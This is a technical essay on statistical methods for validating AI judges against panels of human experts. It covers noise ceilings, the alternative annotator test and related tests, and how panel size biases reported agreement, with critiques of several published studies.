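The ceiling from the split-half method depends heavily on how the experts are divided. Experts A, B, C and D can be split into pairs in three ways, which give ceilings of 0.79, 1.00 and 0.92. Maier and colleagues advise averaging over many splits, after applying the Spearman-Brown formula but before taking the square root, which gives 0.91 here. They prefer the variance method for panels with an odd number of experts, such as five, because these can't be split into equal halves.

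Schrimpf and colleagues introduced a more elaborate method, leave-one-out prediction, in 2021 for studies in which each trial comes from a different person. Researchers fit a regression to predict one person's recording from everyone else's, and repeat this with larger and larger groups. They then extrapolate the prediction score to an infinitely large group, assuming that it rises with group size n in proportion to 1 − e^(−n/τ), where τ sets how fast it levels off. With a panel, such a regression could give more weight to the careful experts, but it needs far more than five items. Maier and colleagues think the estimated ceiling is too low because the assumed curve levels off too early and doesn't account for the regression's prediction errors on new data. That may be why published models of the brain so often score above the ceiling.

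### Simulated and recorded brains

Maier and colleagues derived formulas for what the other four estimators should give, then checked them on simulated recordings from a grid of 100 voxels (small blocks of brain tissue), for which they knew the true ceiling. They also applied the estimators to three sets of real recordings:

- brain scans of one person who saw the same 100 images 12 times
- electrical recordings from one person who saw the same 200 images 80 times
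- brain scans of 16 people who each watched a 48-minute episode of the television series *Sherlock* once

For simulated repeated trials that differed only by random noise, the results agreed with the formulas. The split-half and variance methods matched the true ceiling for predicting the mean. As the researchers added trials, the leave-one-out correlation rose towards the single-trial ceiling and the trial-to-mean correlation fell towards it. In real recordings from one person, the curves had the same shapes, and the split-half and variance methods gave nearly the same estimates.

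The real recordings are weaker evidence than the simulations. Nobody knows the true ceiling for a real brain, and Maier and colleagues point out that quite different ceilings could produce the same curves. The *Sherlock* recordings also come from different people, whose brains differ in more than random noise, and the estimators then tend to underestimate the ceiling.

Even with trials of one kind, the split-half and variance methods overestimated the ceiling when it was low and there were few trials. Chance sometimes makes the estimated signal variance negative, and both methods then set it to zero. They keep the estimates that chance has made too high, so the average is too high. Longer recordings reduce the problem. A study of a small panel that barely agrees on a short list of reports may overstate the panel's ceiling for the same reason.

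The estimates also depend on errors being independent. If noise is correlated between trials, all the estimators include it in the signal and come out too high. Slow drifts during a brain-scanning session can cause this correlation, and so could experts on a panel discussing the reports before scoring them.

For repeated trials of one kind, Maier and colleagues recommend the variance method when the reference is the mean. When the reference is a single trial, they recommend reporting the leave-one-out correlation as a lower bound and the trial-to-mean correlation as an upper bound.

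For any one expert, the upper bound holds only if that expert's noise variance is at least half the panel's average. Suppose that the signal has variance 1 and the five experts' errors have an average variance of 1, but one expert's errors have a variance of only 0.2. That expert's ceiling is √(1/1.2) = 0.91, but the expert correlates at only 0.87 with the mean of all five, because the other experts' errors add noise to the mean. The upper bound averaged over the whole panel does hold if the researcher uses the mean of the standardised ratings, since no single set of scores can have a higher average correlation with those experts.

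### Dividing a score by the ceiling

Brain researchers usually report a predictor's score as a fraction of the ceiling. Under the model, this fraction is the judge's correlation with the signal, c. In the four-expert example, the judge's correlation with the panel mean is 0.86, and dividing that by the ceiling of 0.90 gives about 0.96. Its average correlation with the individual experts is 0.69, and dividing that by the estimated single-expert ceiling, √0.52 ≈ 0.72, also gives about 0.96. The raw scores differ only because the panel mean is less noisy than a single expert's scores.

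Dividing by the wrong ceiling can make a judge look better than it is. In the running example, the judge's score of 0.65 against the panel mean is 71% of the correct ceiling of 0.91, but 92% of the single-expert ceiling of 0.71. A researcher could miss this mistake because 92% is a plausible result. In the four-expert example, the same mistake gives 0.86 / 0.72 = 119%, which is above 100% and should at least make the researcher check the calculation.

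The fraction is also easy to misread as a share of variance. A judge with c = 0.71 reaches 71% of the ceiling but accounts for c², or about half, of the signal's variance.

Dividing a raw score by the noise ceiling is useful because raw scores from different panels are not comparable. In the audit of AI judges on occupational tasks, a raw correlation of 0.25 would be over 80% of the estimated ceiling for single occupations but under 30% of the ceiling for families of occupations.

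Dividing by the ceiling also carries any uncertainty about the ceiling into the result. The audit's ceiling for single occupations was so uncertain that the same 0.25 could be anywhere from about 63% of the ceiling to almost twice the ceiling, which would make the fraction close to meaningless.

When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the raw score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1. For a judge with an average correlation of 0.50 with single experts and a lower bound of 0.63, the interval is 0.50 to 0.79. If the upper bound of 0.77 is also trustworthy, the interval narrows to between 0.65 and 0.79. The true value in the running example is 0.71. An interval looks less impressive in an abstract than a single percentage, but it shows the uncertainty in the ceiling.

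### What a judge at the ceiling has achieved

If the best model falls short of the ceiling, Nili and colleagues advise looking for a better one. If it reaches the ceiling and the ceiling is far below 1, they advise improving the experiment, because the data are too noisy to reveal the model's remaining faults. For an AI judge, this could mean clearer instructions for the experts, more time per report or a larger panel.

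A judge at the ceiling has matched everything these ratings can measure on these items. That is an achievement when the ceiling is 0.98, but when it is 0.30, many mediocre judges would be hard to tell apart from a perfect one.

Schütt and colleagues mark a model as falling short only if it scores significantly below the lower bound. This protects good models from unfair criticism, but the test will usually miss a judge whose true score lies between the lower bound and the ceiling. With little data, it will usually miss worse judges too. The absence of a significant shortfall is therefore weak evidence that a judge is as good as it could be.

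A judge that reaches the ceiling can still be wrong, because any bias the experts share counts as signal. Maier and colleagues treat brain recordings in a similar way. They count a change in heart rate that follows the same events in every trial as part of the signal, because a model could in principle predict it.

Guo and colleagues note that in earlier tests with randomly chosen faces, models built on very different theories of face perception also all came close to the ceiling. They therefore compared six neural networks that shared a design but had learned different tasks, such as identifying people or recognising objects. On random frontal views of computer-generated faces, no network predicted people's judgments significantly better than any other. The researchers then searched for pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed as much as possible. On those pairs, two of the networks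 did significantly worse than the other four, and the gap between the best network and the ceiling grew.

Developers of AI judges could use this method by asking experts to rate the reports on which their candidate judges disagree most. In an ordinary set of reports, the longer ones may also be better, so a judge that mostly rewards length could score close to the ceiling. It would fall further below the ceiling on a set that included long, poor reports and short, excellent ones.

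## The case for a replacement test instead of a benchmark number

Suppose an AI judge correlates at 0.61 with the mean of four experts. In the running example, a held-out expert would get 0.63 and a perfect judge 0.89. A hospital still can't decide from these numbers whether the judge may stand in for a physician. The judge did slightly worse than a typical expert but costs far less, and neither the baseline nor the ceiling determines whether a shortfall of 0.02 is acceptable. With few reports, the shortfall could also be due to chance.

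People who favour a replacement test want a yes-or-no answer on whether the AI judge can replace an expert. Before looking at the results, the researcher sets a margin, the largest loss that the judge's lower cost would justify. A non-inferiority test then checks whether the data rule out a larger loss.

A non-inferiority test therefore requires evidence that using the judge would not cause a large loss. Less data makes this test harder to pass, because a large loss remains plausible, but makes the confidence-interval condition of Zhao and colleagues easier to meet.

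### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of this kind, the alt-test. It starts from the leave-one-out procedure but compares the judge with the held-out expert item by item:

1. Hold out one expert and score that expert's rating of each item against the ratings of the other n − 1 experts. For categories, the score is the share of the others who chose the same category. For numbers, it is the root mean squared distance to the others' ratings, and smaller is better.
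2. Score the judge's rating of each item against the same n − 1 experts.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share, at worst, falls short of the expert's by less than the margin.
5. Repeat for every expert, correct for having run several tests, and pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the experts.

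In the earlier table, experts A, B, C and D gave report 1 scores of 3, 2, 4 and 5, and the judge gave it 3. With D held out, the root mean squared distance to the other three experts' scores is 2.16 for D and 0.82 for the judge, so the judge does better than D on this report.

Calderon and colleagues call the two shares in step 3 advantage probabilities. To test the difference between them, give each item a value d of −1 if the judge is closer, 1 if the expert is closer and 0 for a tie. If d̄ is the average of these values, s their standard deviation and ε the margin, the test statistic is

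t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √N)

A strongly negative t is a win for the judge.

The correction in step 5 is the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. It remains valid when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because each expert is part of the reference for the others. With three experts, the judge wins against all of them if the largest p-value is at most 0.027. Otherwise, it wins against two if the middle p-value is at most 0.018.

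Because the test counts wins, one very weak expert adds only one win for the judge, instead of pulling down an average.

### How the margin decides the result

In an invented case with 100 items, the judge is closer to the other experts on 22 items, the held-out expert is closer on 18, and 60 are ties. The advantage probabilities are 0.82 for the judge and 0.78 for the expert, so d̄ is −0.04. The standard deviation of d is 0.634, and dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 0.063.

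| Margin | Test statistic | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | −2.2 | 0.015 |
| 0.15 | −3.0 | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | −3.8 | 0.0001 |

The judge wins easily with a margin of 0.15. Without the margin, it would have to be demonstrably better than the expert, and a lead of 22 to 18 could easily be luck. A lead in the same proportion would need nearly 700 items to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

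A judge that is clearly worse than the experts can also pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, the judge and an expert tie on 600, the expert is closer on 280, and the judge is closer on 120. The judge loses on 70% of the items that are not ties. Yet with a margin of 0.2 the test statistic is −2.1, and the judge would pass if all three experts on a panel gave the same counts. A margin that large is worrying in medical or legal work, where the harm from a mistake may far outweigh the money saved on an expert's time.

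The choice of margin also affects the results in practice. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four language models, nearly every result was a fail below 0.05 and a pass above 0.3. They reply that any margin can be valid if the researcher justifies it, taking into account factors such as the consequences of mistakes. That is a fair answer if the researcher fixes the margin in advance. Otherwise, a researcher who wants a pass can usually find a margin that gives one.

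### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two could not process images, which excluded them from two datasets. When the models received plain instructions and no worked examples, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed.

| Task | Human raters | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
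| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Star rating in a restaurant review | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Description of an abstract shape | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| Framing of climate articles | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
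| Choice between two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

On the three tasks with expert raters, only 2 of 18 combinations passed, compared with 23 of 38 on the other tasks, even though the margin for experts was the most generous. The tasks differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that experts are harder to replace, but it suggests that results from crowd workers may not apply to experts. Adding four worked examples to the prompt improved results on summary quality, where two models then beat at least half of the experts, on average over random subsets of 100 items.

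The skin-lesion results show that a yes-or-no test can sharply separate similar judges. The four models' correlations with the human ratings ranged only from 0.67 to 0.73, but the weakest model won against none of the six raters and the strongest won against all of them. The overall result also hid the fact that every model passed the test on colour features, while the models struggled with shape.

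The advantage probability is easy to misread because ties can make it large. On the chatbot conversations, GPT-4o had an average advantage probability of 0.77 but did not win against any expert. The measure is more useful for ranking judges, but for tasks with categories it ranked the models almost exactly as accuracy did (a rank correlation of 0.92). The alt-test is therefore mainly useful for deciding whether a judge can replace the experts, and adds little for a developer choosing among several judges.

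### Swapping one rating on each item

The alt-test needs experts who have each rated many of the same items, but often a different few people rate each item, or the dataset does not identify the raters. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Three of the six researchers also created the alt-test, so the newer test refines the same approach and is not independent support for it.

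To run the AltRA-Test, a researcher draws N items at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed. For each item, the researcher draws k human ratings, usually three, and makes a second copy in which the judge's rating replaces one of them. Krippendorff's alpha then measures agreement among the all-human ratings and among the mixed ratings. The researcher repeats these steps several hundred times. The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha is no more than the margin below the human panel's in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

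The margin adapts to how much people disagree. For panels of three, it is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

The judge may therefore increase disagreement by at most 10%. A human alpha of 0.9 can fall to 0.89, and one of 0.5 can fall to 0.45. For a panel of k experts, the researcher multiplies the margin by 3/k, because replacing one rating in ten changes alpha much less than replacing one in three.

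Omar and colleagues tested the method on simulated ratings with known true labels. Six people and one judge chose among four labels, at 25 combinations of noise levels. With 200 items, judges that were less noisy than the people passed 98% of the time, and noisier judges passed about 1% of the time. When the researchers varied each test's margin and limited the pass rate of noisier judges to 5%, the AltRA-Test accepted more of the better judges than the alt-test did. They think this is because the AltRA-Test pools all the ratings into one statistic, while the alt-test splits them by person.

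The simulations are good evidence that the test can work, but Omar and colleagues also used them to choose the constant 0.1, so the 98% and 1% are results for a margin tuned to this set-up. The constant also worked for two other distributions of labels.

On real data, they tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with up to 300 items from each. When the models reasoned before answering, 71 of the 201 judge-dataset pairs (35%) passed. In 49 of those 71, the judge raised the panel's agreement. The count rises to 95 if each judge uses its best of up to five prompting methods, though choosing the method after seeing the results probably means some pairs passed by luck.

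Every judge passed on restaurant star ratings, but none passed on photo caption quality, for which the human alpha was 0.87. The best judge reduced alpha on the caption task by only 0.02, but that exceeded the margin of 0.013.

One dataset of photographs came with true labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's decisions against them. The average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. That is an impressive record, but naming the object in a photograph is a much easier task to define than grading a legal answer.

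### Equivalence and the Statistical Turing Test

Both of these tests are one-sided, so they accept a judge that is better than the experts. An equivalence test is two-sided, so a judge fails if it differs from the experts by more than the margin in either direction.

In the running example, with R1 = 0.5, three experts have an expected alpha of about 0.50. Replacing one of them with a judge whose scores match the signal exactly raises alpha to 0.60. The AltRA-Test would pass this judge, but an equivalence test with the same margin of 0.05 would fail it because the increase in alpha exceeds the margin. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that switching to the equivalence rule cut the pass rate of better judges from 98% to 3%.

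He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, proposed an equivalence test called the Statistical Turing Test. They compute the alpha of a human group, replace each member in turn with the model, and compare the mixed groups' average alpha with the original group's over many random resamples of the items. The equivalence margin is a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the difference between the original group's alpha and that of a second human group that rated the same items.

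They tried GPT-4o mini on 100 movie ratings and 100 political statements that people had rated for truthfulness. On the movies, alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed with a margin of 0.025 and a p-value of 0.004. On the political statements, alpha was 0.098 for the people and 0.100 with the model, but the model failed with a p-value of 0.155. He and colleagues attribute this to the small margin and the more variable results. A judge can also fail an equivalence test because the data are too noisy to show equivalence, so the failure is not evidence of a large difference.

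In a control experiment, He and colleagues replaced people with random labels on the political statements, and the larger of the two p-values was 0.092. The random labels also failed, but they came closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did. This is a bigger problem for the test. The group's 43 members barely agreed with one another, so replacing one of them with almost anything would have changed little.

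The test also treats every resample as a separate observation in a t-test. Running more resamples of the same 100 items can therefore lower the p-value without adding evidence. On the movie ratings, the p-values did tend to fall as the number of resamples grew.

An equivalence test makes sense when researchers need ratings that vary the way people's do, for example to measure how much audiences disagree. It is the wrong test for grading, because it can reject a judge for being more reliable than the experts, and a hospital has no reason to turn down a judge that is more reliable than its physicians.

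### How many experts and items the tests need

| Test | Smallest panel | Recommended items |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-test | 3 experts | 50 to 100 |
| AltRA-Test | 3 ratings per item | About 100 |
| Statistical Turing Test | 4 people, in two groups | At least 80 |

The alt-test's figure assumes a generous margin. With a margin of 0.2, the best model for each dataset usually began to pass before 100 items, and on half of the datasets before 50. With a margin of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 items, and on three datasets, all with expert raters, it never passed. Calderon and colleagues set a minimum of 30 items for the t-test. They advise against panels of two because the result would depend only on which expert the judge resembles more.

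In simulation, 100 items were enough for the AltRA-Test to accept 88% of the better judges. The test needs more items when judges give pass-or-fail verdicts. With two labels, it accepted 82% of the better judges even with 200 items, compared with at least 98% with four or more labels. Chance agreement is higher with two labels, so a difference in quality is harder to detect.

Some projects can afford only one expert. Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing the judge with non-experts in that case, using the expert's ratings as the reference. A pass would justify using the judge instead of hiring more non-experts, but it wouldn't show that the judge can replace the expert.

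### Beating individuals by predicting the consensus

A judge can beat every expert without rating like any of them. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that gives the mean of all the experts' scores would have an advantage probability of 1. For example, the mean score for report 1 is 3.5. When D is held out, the other three experts average 3, so D's score of 5 is 2 points from their average, while the overall mean is only 0.5 points from it. In a panel of n experts, the held-out expert's score is always n times as far from the others' average as the overall mean is. Similarly, for categories, a judge that predicts the majority vote never does worse than the held-out expert.

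No real judge knows the experts' ratings in advance, but a judge only has to be less noisy than an expert to beat that expert. It can therefore beat every expert on the panel and still score far below the noise ceiling.

Calderon and colleagues see nothing wrong with rewarding a judge for matching the consensus. True labels are usually unavailable, so they use the panel's collective opinion as a substitute and consider a judge successful if it predicts that opinion. Omar and colleagues also argue that when ratings are used to train or evaluate a model, the signal that people share is what matters. This is convincing for most uses of an AI judge, although no test of this kind can detect errors that the judge shares with the experts.

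### When experts barely agree

The consensus is less useful when it contains little signal. Suppose a judge never reads the reports and gives every one the same score, the panel's average across all reports. Its squared distance from the mean of the other experts averages S + E/(n − 1), because it misses all of the signal. The held-out expert's squared distance averages E + E/(n − 1), because of that expert's own error. In the running example S equals E, so the judge and the expert are equally close to that mean on average. If signal and errors follow normal distributions, each is closer on half of the reports, and with enough reports the judge passes the alt-test at any positive margin. If R1 is below 0.5, it passes even with a margin of zero.

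Calderon and colleagues describe a similar case in which experts gave 89% of summaries the top score of 5 for consistency, so a judge that always answered 5 would tie on most items and pass. They propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. When raters are noisy and there are many categories, they advise reporting an ordinary measure alongside the test. Correlation would detect the judge that never reads the reports, because its scores don't vary. The AltRA-Test would also detect it, because replacing one of three experts with this judge would lower the expected alpha from 0.50 to 0.25, far more than the permitted 0.05.

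The AltRA-Test is less reliable when human agreement is low, which is also when its margin is widest. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that chose labels at random never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. They therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their own datasets are below that threshold. These account for 39 of the 201 pairs, so the overall pass rate includes results from datasets on which they would not recommend using the test.

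Weak experts also make the alt-test easier to pass, and a researcher could recruit careless ones on purpose. Calderon and colleagues admit that their procedure cannot fully prevent this. They ask researchers to describe the experts, publish the ratings and report how well the experts agree. If agreement is low, they recommend using more items and a margin below 0.1. They also note that when the judge is as noisy as the experts, heavy disagreement makes a pass less likely, because researchers can't tell from the data whether the judge or the expert is closer.

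Omar and colleagues accept that when panel members hardly agree, passing the test can justify replacing a rater without making the ratings useful. Replacing one nearly random rater with a cheaper one does little harm, but they advise obtaining human ratings that agree reasonably well before running the test.

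## How panel size biases the comparison

The alt-test compares the judge and the held-out expert with the same n − 1 experts. In many studies that report a plain agreement score, researchers instead score the judge against the mean of all n experts, since that is the best reference they have, but score each held-out expert against the mean of only the other n − 1. The judge's reference is less noisy, which raises the judge's score even if it is no better than an expert.

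Few people would object to scoring the AI and each expert against references of the same size, but it is harder to decide what that size should be, because an expert's expected score rises with the size of the reference.

### A judge exactly as good as an expert

Suppose a judge is statistically identical to an expert: it tracks the same signal, with an independent error of the same variance. A fair comparison should produce a tie. The held-out expert's expected correlation is √(R1 × R(n − 1)), as before. The judge was never on the panel, so its reference can include all n experts, and its expected correlation is √(R1 × Rn). With R1 = 0.5:

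| Panel size n | Two experts with each other | Held-out expert against n − 1 | Identical judge against all n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With a panel of three, the judge appears to beat the expert by 0.61 to 0.58, a lead of 6%. The lead shrinks to 2% with five experts and 0.5% with ten. It is larger when the experts are noisier. If R1 is 0.2, the judge scores 0.29 and the expert 0.26 with a panel of three, a lead of 13%.

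The bias also lets a judge that is worse than an expert get the same score. To reach 0.58 against the mean of three experts, a judge needs a correlation of only 0.67 with the signal, while an expert has 0.71. Such a judge has 25% more error variance than an expert. With ten experts, a judge can have only 2% more and still match them. Uehara used the reliability of the full panel, rather than the panel minus one, to predict one rater's agreement with the consensus, but with about 80 raters the difference is less than 0.001.

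In the table, the held-out expert's score rises with panel size, although the experts are equally good in every row. Suppose two hospitals recruit physicians from the same population. One recruits three and reports a baseline of 0.58, and the other recruits ten and reports 0.67. A judge that correlates at 0.64 with the mean of the ten physicians would score above the first baseline and below the second. The second comparison is the right one, so this judge is slightly worse than a physician. A baseline is hard to interpret without the size of the panel that produced it.

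### The panel mean beside pairwise agreement

A larger error comes from comparing the judge's agreement with the panel mean against the agreement between two individual experts. With three experts, the identical judge then appears to win by 0.61 to 0.50, and a judge with twice an expert's error variance would tie. A bigger panel makes this error worse, because the judge's agreement with the panel mean rises while pairwise agreement stays at 0.50. With an unlimited panel, a judge could have three times an expert's error variance and still tie.

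*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured the effect on real data. Three people and a set of language models labelled the same texts. The models' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 higher on average when they were compared with the people's majority vote instead of with individual people, although the texts, instructions and model outputs were the same. The main analysis therefore compares each model with individual people, just as it compares the people with one another.

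SimLex-999, an older example, is a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity. The dataset's page at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory gives an average rank correlation of 0.67 between two raters and 0.78 between one rater and the average of all the others, and suggests that the higher figure may be the fairer standard for a model. One system on the page scored 0.68, just above the first figure and 0.10 below the second.

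### How the mismatch affects published verdicts

Several studies from 2026 compare a judge's agreement with a panel's average to people's agreement with one another. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) used the average of 16 experts. The judge's correlation with that average was substantially higher than the correlation between two experts, and the paper treats this as evidence that the judge tracks the consensus well. But with 16 experts, a judge no better than a single expert would be expected to correlate with the average at 0.69 when two experts correlate at 0.50, and at 0.40 when they correlate at 0.20, so an ordinary expert would also have had a large lead.

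A reader can often undo the mismatch. The judge's average correlation with individual raters equals its correlation with the mean of their standardised ratings, multiplied by √(r̄ + (1 − r̄)/n), where r̄ is the average pairwise correlation among the n raters. Like the upper bound on the noise ceiling, this formula requires no assumption about errors, but it is only approximate if the raters' scores have different spreads. The table applies the formula to two studies and includes a third that published the judge's average correlation with individual raters.

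| What the judge rated | Judge with the mean of three people | Judge with one person | Two people with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicality of chatbot answers | 0.57 | 0.43 (estimate) | 0.34 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.43 | 0.28 (estimate) | 0.15 |
| Coverage in video summaries | 0.71 | 0.65 (estimate) | 0.76 |
| Meaning preserved in translation | 0.78 (mean of three judges) | 0.65 | 0.71 |

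The chatbot answers come from Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), who studied in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* whether models treat people differently because of their names. Five annotators shared the rating of 198 answers, with three ratings for each answer. The judges agreed with the average rating better than annotators agreed with one another, probably because averaging smooths out individual noise, according to Abeliuk and colleagues. Averaging does explain part of the lead, but after the adjustment the judges still agree with a single annotator better than another annotator does. Part of the remaining lead may come from selection, because the researchers reported whichever model correlated best with the annotators on each quality.

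For the video summaries, the adjustment leads to a much less favourable conclusion about the judge. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), three undergraduates scored 240 items, and their pairwise correlations were 0.776, 0.715 and 0.777. The paper describes the judge's 0.71 with their mean as comparable to the lower end of human agreement. The three correlations are enough to work out what each student would have scored as the held-out rater. For the first student, whose correlations with the other two are 0.776 and 0.715, it is

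(0.776 + 0.715) / √(2 + 2 × 0.777) = 0.79

The other two students get 0.84 and 0.79, so the baseline is 0.81. Against the same pairs of students, the judge would average about 0.69. It is clearly worse than all three students, and its score looked comparable only because it was measured against the mean of all three.

*M-GATE* reports a correlation of 0.78 between the mean score of three judges and the mean score of three professional linguists, and describes this as at least as high as the linguists' agreement with each other, 0.71. The matching human figure would be the correlation between the mean scores of two separate panels of three linguists. If errors are independent, that correlation equals R3, which is 0.88 when R1 is 0.71. The panel of judges is therefore a weaker substitute for a second panel of linguists than the paper's comparison suggests. Individual judges also fall short,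 since one judge and one linguist correlate at only 0.65, compared with 0.71 for two linguists.

The mismatch does less harm in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which validated judges on three scores with labels combined from five experts. The judges' kappas with the combined labels were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, and the paper compares each with the range of kappas between pairs of experts. This is a lenient standard, because a judge needs only to match the pair that agrees least. On validity, the judge's 0.82 only equalled the lowest pair's kappa, even though the combined reference gave the judge an advantage. The paper also reports kappas between the judge and individual experts, which run from 0.66 to 0.88. Kappas between pairs of experts ran from 0.62 to 0.91 over the three scores, so this like-for-like comparison gives some evidence that the judges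 are close to the experts.

### A human figure from after a debate

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divided the judge's agreement by a figure for the human raters. The system suggests improvements to websites, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each suggestion was useful. Three PhD students with industry experience independently rated 43 suggestions. Their Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.38. They then debated their ratings and changed nine labels, which raised kappa to 0.72.

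The judge's kappa with the students' majority vote was 0.48. Chowdhury and colleagues divided this by 0.724, the mean Cohen's kappa between pairs of students, and concluded that the judge reached 67% of human agreement. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, kappa was 0.591 and the same calculation gave 82%.

They do not state which round of rating the 0.724 comes from, but it is almost certainly the one after the debate. When the same three people rate every item, the mean Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa are usually close, and 0.724 nearly equals the value from after the debate and is almost twice the value from before it. It therefore measures how well the students agreed after persuading each other in a discussion that the judge took no part in.

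If the denominator were the 0.38 from the independent round, the same two judges would reach 126% and 156% of human agreement. Those percentages would also be misleading, because a majority vote is a less noisy reference than a single student. Agreement between two people is not a ceiling for a judge scored against a vote of three, although Chowdhury and colleagues call 0.724 the appropriate ceiling. They could resolve this with their existing data by computing the judge's kappa against each student's independent ratings, then comparing the average with the students' own pairwise kappa from the same round.

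### Individuals compared with individuals

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for a benchmark of harmful social behaviour by chatbots, such as flattery or claims to have feelings. Six annotators worked in three pairs, and each pair labelled 30 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 90. Its kappa with individual annotators was 0.71, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.76. In a second study of 180 responses, the figures were 0.65 and 0.73.

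Every comparison has one rater on each side, so the gaps of 0.05 and 0.08 are a fair estimate of how far the judge trails a human annotator. If Huang and colleagues had used a majority vote of three as the judge's reference, an increase of 0.08, the average in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, would have been enough to hide either gap. In the second study, the judge was weakest on flattery, where it agreed with annotators 70% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time.

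A matched comparison can also favour the judge. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people compared each of ten pairs of research reports. The judge agreed with an individual's choice 68% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 58% of the time. Both rates measure agreement with one person, so the choice of reference did not create the judge's lead. But with only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%, so the lead may be due to chance.

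### Ways to match the references

The simplest remedy is to score the judge n times, each time against the same n − 1 experts that the held-out expert is scored against, and average the results. In the worked example with four experts, this gave 0.84 instead of 0.86. It needs no new ratings and little computing time. The drawback is that the reference has one expert fewer than is available. With a panel of three, that leaves two experts, who can disagree on a pass-or-fail verdict and so produce no majority.

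An extra expert can fix that, as the fourth physician did for Zhao and colleagues. When one physician was compared with the other two, the fourth had to rate only the decisions on which those two disagreed. The result is the same as a majority vote of three, since a third vote matters only when the first two differ. Each physician's reference therefore had the same effective size as the judge's, which was the full panel. The match is exact only if the fourth physician judged the disputed decisions as independently as the others did.

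Random draws suit datasets in which the number of experts varies from item to item. For each item, the researcher randomly draws one expert to hold out and k others as the reference, scores both the judge and the held-out expert against that reference, and repeats the process many times. Using the same k in two studies removes panel size as a source of difference between their baselines. However, the method wastes ratings and excludes items with fewer than k + 1 experts. Because the held-out expert also differs from item to item, differences in strictness will make the combined held-out ratings look noisier than any real expert's, unless the researcher first subtracts each expert's average rating.

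*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic scoring of students' answers, replaced each human rater in turn with a model and compared Krippendorff's alpha for the human and mixed panels, as in the Statistical Turing Test. It used no combined reference, and both panels had the same number of members, so neither had an advantage from size. This method shows the effect on the panel but doesn't give the judge a separate score. The study also replaced two raters at once, which needs more care because two models that make the same mistakes can raise alpha without rating any better.

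The cleanest design uses a separate reference panel whose members never serve as held-out experts, so the judge and every competing expert are compared with the same reference. This design also needs the most experts. A study with six experts could use three as competitors and three as the reference, but it would estimate both the baseline and the reference from half as many people.

### Which size to report

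Once the references match, the choice of size matters less than it might seem. Against the mean of k experts, a judge that correlates at c with the signal scores c × √Rk and an expert outside the reference scores √R1 × √Rk, so the ratio of the two scores is c / √R1 for every k. For a judge with c = 0.89 and experts with R1 = 0.5:

| Experts in the reference | Expert | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
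| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

The judge scores 26% higher than the expert in every row. So under the model, the size of the reference can't change which of them scores higher, but it does change the gap in points.

Any study with at least two raters per item can report scores against a reference of one expert, so readers can compare results across studies. But both scores are low with this reference, and 0.63 could make the judge look poor. A reference of unlimited experts would come closest to showing how well the judge tracks the profession's shared opinion, which is what most people want to know. Nobody can recruit that panel, so the figure has to come from a statistical correction. Almost the only reason to use n − 1 experts is that this is the largest reference the researcher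 can use for both the judge and the left-out expert without a correction.
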